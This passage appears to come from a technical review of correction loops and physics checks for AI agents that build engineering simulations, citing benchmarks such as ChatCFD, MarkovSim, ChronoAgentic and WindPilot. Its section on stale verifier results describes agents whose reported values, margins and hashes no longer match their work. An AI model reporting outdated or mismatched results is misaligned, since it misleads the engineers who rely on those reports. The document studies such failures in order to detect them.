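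Adhikari and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when to consult the database. If the request includes the material's properties, the agent uses them directly. If the material is well known, the agent looks it up only when it needs to, such as after a failure. If the material is unfamiliar, the system retrieves information before the agent starts. They checked this rule only against tasks that the system had already attempted. Requiring a look-up before every run worked less well, and three of 50 tasks failed because the agent ran out of steps or time.

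Their rule does not cover a material that is also missing from the database. In that case, the agent should ask the user for the specific value instead of reporting only that the simulation failed. In Kumar's cavity simulation, for example, `nu` already appeared in the log as the missing entry. If the original request did not include the viscosity, the agent could have asked for it after the first failed run.

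## Runs that finish with the wrong physics

A simulation can run without errors even if its material properties are invented, a load points in the wrong direction, a boundary condition is unsuitable or the mesh is too coarse, because the solver only computes what follows from its input files.

A correction loop that stops at the first run to finish without errors cannot repair these cases, because a fault that produces no error message never triggers a correction. Raising the cap on attempts makes no difference, because the loop ends before using the extra attempts. According to *CFD Forge* (2026), most of the CFD agents it reviews either accept any run that finishes without errors, with accuracy measured only later, or rely on a person or a language model to judge the result.

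Suppose a steel bracket should carry a downward load, but an agent applies the load upward. In a linear analysis, every displacement and stress changes sign but keeps its size, and the solver converges just as well. The von Mises stress, a common measure of how close a metal is to yielding, does not change, so a check on its peak value would not catch the error. But the direction of a load can decide whether a part is safe, since a slender strut may buckle when pushed but not when pulled with the same force.

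### A boundary condition that only causes warnings

One of the two harder faults Kumar built for IteraSim is in a wall condition of pitzDaily, a case in which air flows over a step into a wider channel. Kumar switched the turbulence model to k-ω SST, which computes ω, the rate at which turbulence dies away relative to its energy. Near a wall, ω rises steeply, and OpenFOAM's `omegaWallFunction` supplies a suitable value there. Kumar instead left the wall at `zeroGradient`, which sets the slope of ω to zero.

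The solver still converges. In places the computed ω falls below zero, which is physically impossible, so OpenFOAM replaces the negative values with small positive ones and prints a "bounding omega" warning. The warnings fill the log, but no fatal error occurs. The run ends with the wrong wall friction, which can shift the point where the flow rejoins the wall behind the step.

A loop that checks only for fatal errors would accept this result. Treating every warning as a failure would cause false alarms, because the same warning often appears in the early iterations of a sound run and then stops. A better rule would reject a run only if the warnings continue to the end. Another rule could check that a k-ω SST case has a suitable condition for ω at every wall before the solver starts. Both rules need almost no computation, but a programmer has to think of them in advance.

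### How often clean runs are wrong

In *ChatCFD*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an OpenFOAM agent on 315 cases. Its execution success rate was 82.1%, but its "physical fidelity", the paper's measure of whether a runnable simulation is scientifically meaningful, was 68.12%.

Later papers describe this measure differently. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* describes it as a combination of checks on the case's conditions, physical models and flow features. Kumar describes it as checks on the computed flow, including conservation of mass and momentum, balances of forces on walls, and agreement with published profiles. The difference matters because a case can have all the right settings and still be inaccurate if its mesh is too coarse. Shi and Zhang, one of whom also co-wrote *ChatCFD*, left the 315 cases out of their main comparison because they could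 not match a success criterion to the published figures.

If both percentages refer to all 315 cases, about 44 of the 259 clean runs (17%) had the wrong physics. If the fidelity figure covers only the cases that ran, about 82 (32%) had the wrong physics, and the agent got only 56% of all cases right. The average cost was $0.208 per case, or about $0.25 per case that ran. The cost per physically correct case was about $0.31 under the first reading and $0.37 under the second.

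ChatCFD also summarizes the physics of each case, and Fan and colleagues scored these summaries at 97.4% for fidelity. The language models could therefore describe the physics much more reliably than they could implement it in the case files. Fan and colleagues also found that some errors persisted because the models tended to choose simpler setups. A loop driven by the solver's log is unlikely to correct this tendency, since simpler setups usually run more easily.

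Shi and Zhang found that, in some configurations on FoamBench, a language model judged more cases to have run properly than passed a strict comparison of flow fields. The difference was roughly 20 percentage points, or about 22 of the 110 cases. It was larger for Foam-Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where more than half of the clean runs failed the comparison. Some of those runs may not have been wrong, because a case with a finer mesh could differ from the reference and be more accurate.

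Current coding agents do much worse on FEABench, a set of problems for COMSOL, a commercial package for simulating several kinds of physics together. Each problem asks for one number, such as a stress or a frequency, and the agent passes if its answer is within 10% of the reference. In Shi and Zhang's tests with a correction loop, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved five of 15 problems, and DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.5-Plus each solved three. A failure could mean that the script crashed or that it ran and gave the wrong number. With only 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate of each of the best two is about 15% to 58%.

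### A review of each modelling step

Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, tested a loop that checks each part of a structural model before building on it. Their agent works in Abaqus and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. It plans the model as a series of steps, such as defining the supports or applying the loads, and tries each step on a temporary copy of the model. Two checks follow:

1. Abaqus reports whether the commands ran.
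2. The agent checks the physics. It reads back properties such as the type and number of elements, and looks at a picture of the model to see, for example, which way a load points.

If both checks pass, the step becomes part of the model; otherwise, the agent revises its commands. It also consults an engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision has important consequences, or after several failed attempts.

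In the experiment, a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, played the engineer. It could see the problem statement, the simulation model, the results, the pictures and the scripts, but not the reference answer. Each review used a fresh instance with no memory of the other reviews. A supervising agent, also running on Opus 4.8, checked every reply before passing it on.

The agent attempted six problems three times each.

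| Problem | Requested result | Runs passed | Error in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic membrane under pressure | Stress | 2 of 3 | −5.1%, no result, +2.1% |
| Hemispherical shell with point loads | Displacement | 3 of 3 | +0.7%, +0.4%, +0.4% |
| Membrane with a hot spot | Stress | 2 of 3 | −0.8%, −0.8%, −198% |
| Sideways buckling of an L-shaped bracket | Buckling load factor | 3 of 3 | +4.1%, +4.1%, +3.7% |
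| Tapered cantilever under gravity | Stress | 3 of 3 | +7.1%, +7.0%, +7.8% |
| Vibration of a deep beam | Frequency | 3 of 3 | −0.03%, −0.04%, −0.03% |

Sixteen of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference, but only 12 came within 5%. Lei and colleagues set the passing limit at 10% because sound models with different meshes or element types can differ by several percent. The cantilever's stress was 7% to 8% too high in all three of its runs, which suggests that they shared a modelling choice.

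Across the 18 runs, the reviewer approved the work at 107 of 134 checkpoints (79.9%) and made corrections at the other 27. Every correction concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or a shape implied by a drawing, rather than the software. This was partly due to the experiment's design, because Abaqus had already reported faulty commands to the agent and the reviewer's role was to either approve the work or correct its intent.

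The cantilever needed no corrections, the shell needed one across its three runs, and the bracket needed three or four in every run. The bracket problem is to find the first positive load factor at which the part buckles. Reversing the load would reverse the sign of every factor, so the first positive one would belong to a different form of buckling. Abaqus would compute it without reporting an error.

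Lei and colleagues did not run the agent without the reviewer, so their results don't show how many passes depended on the reviewer. The bracket results suggest that the reviewer could matter a great deal on some problems. But the reviewer was a stronger model than the agent, so using that model for the whole task might have prevented some of the mistakes.

Eight faults passed the checks on the steps that introduced them and entered the model, where later steps exposed them. The agent repaired seven. The eighth was a unit mismatch between two steps in the membrane problem. It showed up only when the agent extracted the result, and the attempted repair damaged the model so badly that the run ended without an answer.

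The other failed run produced a stress of almost exactly the right size but with the wrong sign, so a region in compression would appear to be in tension. Neither the agent's checks nor the reviewer caught the error.

Lei and colleagues report token use per model call, not per run. In one run of the shell problem, the agent made 789 calls while building and solving the model, each with about 11,000 to 47,000 input tokens. The total was therefore between about 9 and 37 million, at least 25 times as many as Foam-Agent used on an average FoamBench case. This count includes cached tokens, which cost less, but leaves out planning, documentation searches and the reviewer's calls. Limiting the size of each prompt keeps token use from growing with the square of the number of rounds, but a run with hundreds of calls can still use millions of tokens.

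### Trajectories, videos and flow pictures

*ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the motion a simulation produces. Its system turns a written request into a PyChrono program and runs it in three passes, starting with the one that takes the least computing. The first computes the motion without drawing anything, the second draws one picture from each camera, and the third records the full video. If a pass fails, the system stops before the next one.

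A fixed program checks the recorded trajectories for invalid numbers, objects that jump in a single time step, motion that freezes, objects that keep sinking, and contacts that keep vibrating or never settle. A vision model describes the video. A review agent then compares the program's results and the video description with the approved plan. If the vision model reports that nothing moves, for example, the review agent looks at the trajectories before asking for a repair. The coding agent then makes one correction and the sequence starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

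Wang and colleagues tested ChronoAgentic on 80 scenes from PhyWorldBench, a benchmark for text-to-video models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each video contained the requested objects and event, and whether it showed the expected physical behavior. ChronoAgentic met all the criteria in 82.5% of the scenes, compared with 52.5% for the best of ten video generators. The video generators don't run a physics engine, so the comparison does not measure what the correction loop adds. ChronoAgentic also used a Gemini model to check its own videos, so the scoring may have favored it.

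The system's reviewer accepted all 80 simulations, but the judge then failed 14 of them, five for lacking a required object or event and nine for their physics. Several of the nine failures had more to do with appearance than physics. For example, the software draws snow, paint and lava as separate spheres, and the judge did not see them pile up or spread as continuous material.

In one failure, the simulation modeled the water as a rigid transparent block and used a formula to make a cork bob in it, so the water could not respond to the cork. A scan for jumps, freezing and sinking would find nothing abnormal in this motion. It would also miss an object with the wrong mass or friction, as long as the object moved smoothly.

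In another scene, the judge seems to have been wrong. It rejected the simulation because a twig appeared to bend, but the agent had built the twig from rigid pieces joined by breakable welds, so the twig could snap but not bend.

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar visual check to fluid flow. After an OpenFOAM run, one agent decides which quantities to plot and another writes the plotting script. A vision model checks that the pictures are readable, then looks for the expected flow features and judges whether the pictures match the request. If the check fails, the system revises the request and runs the case again.

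In a test of this check, the vision model caught 14 of 16 planted faults that solver-level checks had missed. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, at about 64% to 97%. The catch rate alone also doesn't show how often the check rejects sound work, since a check that rejected every picture would catch all 16 faults.

In one study, the system used four turbulence models to predict the flow behind a step. The vision model found a sign or origin error in the script that measured where the flow rejoined the wall, so the system did not rank the turbulence models by that measurement. The error resembles the sign error that MarkovSim's reviewer missed, but here the pictures of the flow probably provided an independent check.

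### A mesh that changes too little

A picture of the flow is a poor test of whether a mesh is fine enough, because a flow can look smooth and plausible and still be inaccurate. Somasekharan and colleagues therefore rerun each baseline case on a finer mesh and compare quantities such as pressure and drag. A difference of more than 5% triggers a more thorough analysis.

The finer mesh is refined by only about 10% near walls and 5% elsewhere, which may be too little. If the cells became 10% narrower everywhere and the error shrank with the square of the cell width, a drag value that is 25% too high would still be about 20% too high on the finer mesh. The two values would differ by only 4%, so the mesh would pass. Halving the cell width would change the drag by 15% and reveal the error.

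In three dimensions, the stricter test takes about 16 times as much computing as the original run, while a test with cells 10% narrower takes about 1.5 times as much. The smaller change mainly catches meshes so poor that even a slight change alters the answer, so an engineer who needs an accurate drag figure has little choice but to test a larger one.

### Verifier results that no longer apply

An agent can also have a sound verifier and misuse its result. *Trace-Level Failure Boundaries for Engineering Agents* examines this problem in link budgets, which add up a radio signal's gains and losses to check whether it will be strong enough at the receiver. The agents write the design in SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, and can call a tool to do the calculation.

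Agents that looked reliable in clean runs failed when the tool's output, the values in the design file and the later checks no longer agreed. The causes included ambiguous field names, mismatches between what the agent wrote and what the final check examined, and old values left in the agent's memory.

Suppose the tool calculates that a signal has 5 decibels to spare with a dish antenna 2 m across. The agent then reduces the dish to 1 m to save weight but keeps the old result. Halving the diameter removes about 6 decibels, so the signal is now 1 decibel too weak, while the file still records a margin of 5. The calculation was correct when the agent made it, so a better calculator would not help. (The numbers are for illustration.)

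Giving the agent more text from the verifier did not reliably fix such failures. Isolating suspect values from memory helped within limits. A simple safeguard for simulation would be to store each result with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the input files. If the files change, the hash no longer matches, and the software can require a new run.

WindPilot, the system tested in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, uses hashes in this way. Across 30 tasks, its fixed checks found 101 errors, including 14 outdated hashes and 15 mismatches between reported values and the solver's raw output. By the final check, the agent had removed all but four errors, three of which were outdated hashes.

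### What the checks cost

Researchers compared WindPilot with a basic agent that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on tasks such as simulating wind around buildings. The basic agent scored at least 60 points out of 100 on 28 of the 30 tasks, mostly for delivering complete and well-organized files. But it earned points for numerical results, which were worth up to 40, on only six tasks. Many of those 40 points depend on whether a separate program can recompute the reported values from the raw output. WindPilot's fixed checks took an average of 20.8 seconds per task.

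With WindPilot, 17 tasks earned numerical points, and average token use per task fell by 12.9%, from 6.29 to 5.48 million. Total token use divided by the number of tasks that earned numerical points therefore fell by about 69%, from 31 to 10 million. The exact saving is uncertain because each system attempted each task only once.

Giving the agent the requirements in its prompt and a separate working environment did not raise its average score, which was 62.3 on 28 tasks, compared with 62.6 for the basic agent. A version that added the fixed checks, a review by a language model and limits on running time averaged 70.5 on all 30 tasks.

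The model review found faults that the fixed checks missed. In one task, the agent had to compare the air flow in a city with and without heating from the ground. The files passed every fixed check, but the review found that the heat entering at the ground did not match the request. The agent corrected the boundary condition and reran all three cases, which took more computation but simulated the requested problem.

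Even then, the task earned 25 of the 40 numerical points. It received full marks for its raw data and for values that the scorer could recompute, but none of the 15 points for matching a reference solution.

The reviewer was also limited to two calls per task. In 57 calls, it asked for repairs 34 times, found the evidence insufficient 14 times and approved the work 9 times. At least 21 of the 30 tasks therefore ended without its approval. More calls might have led to more repairs, but some of those repairs would have needed new solver runs.

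Running the solver can account for most of the computation in physical checks. Wang and colleagues found that repair was the most computationally demanding stage of ChronoAgentic, because every correction repeats the full simulation and, if the early checks pass, the video recording too. Corrections also sometimes replaced one fault with another. For a long simulation, it makes sense to check load directions, units and boundary conditions before the solver starts, as MarkovSim does, and to leave the pictures and mesh comparisons for cases that pass.
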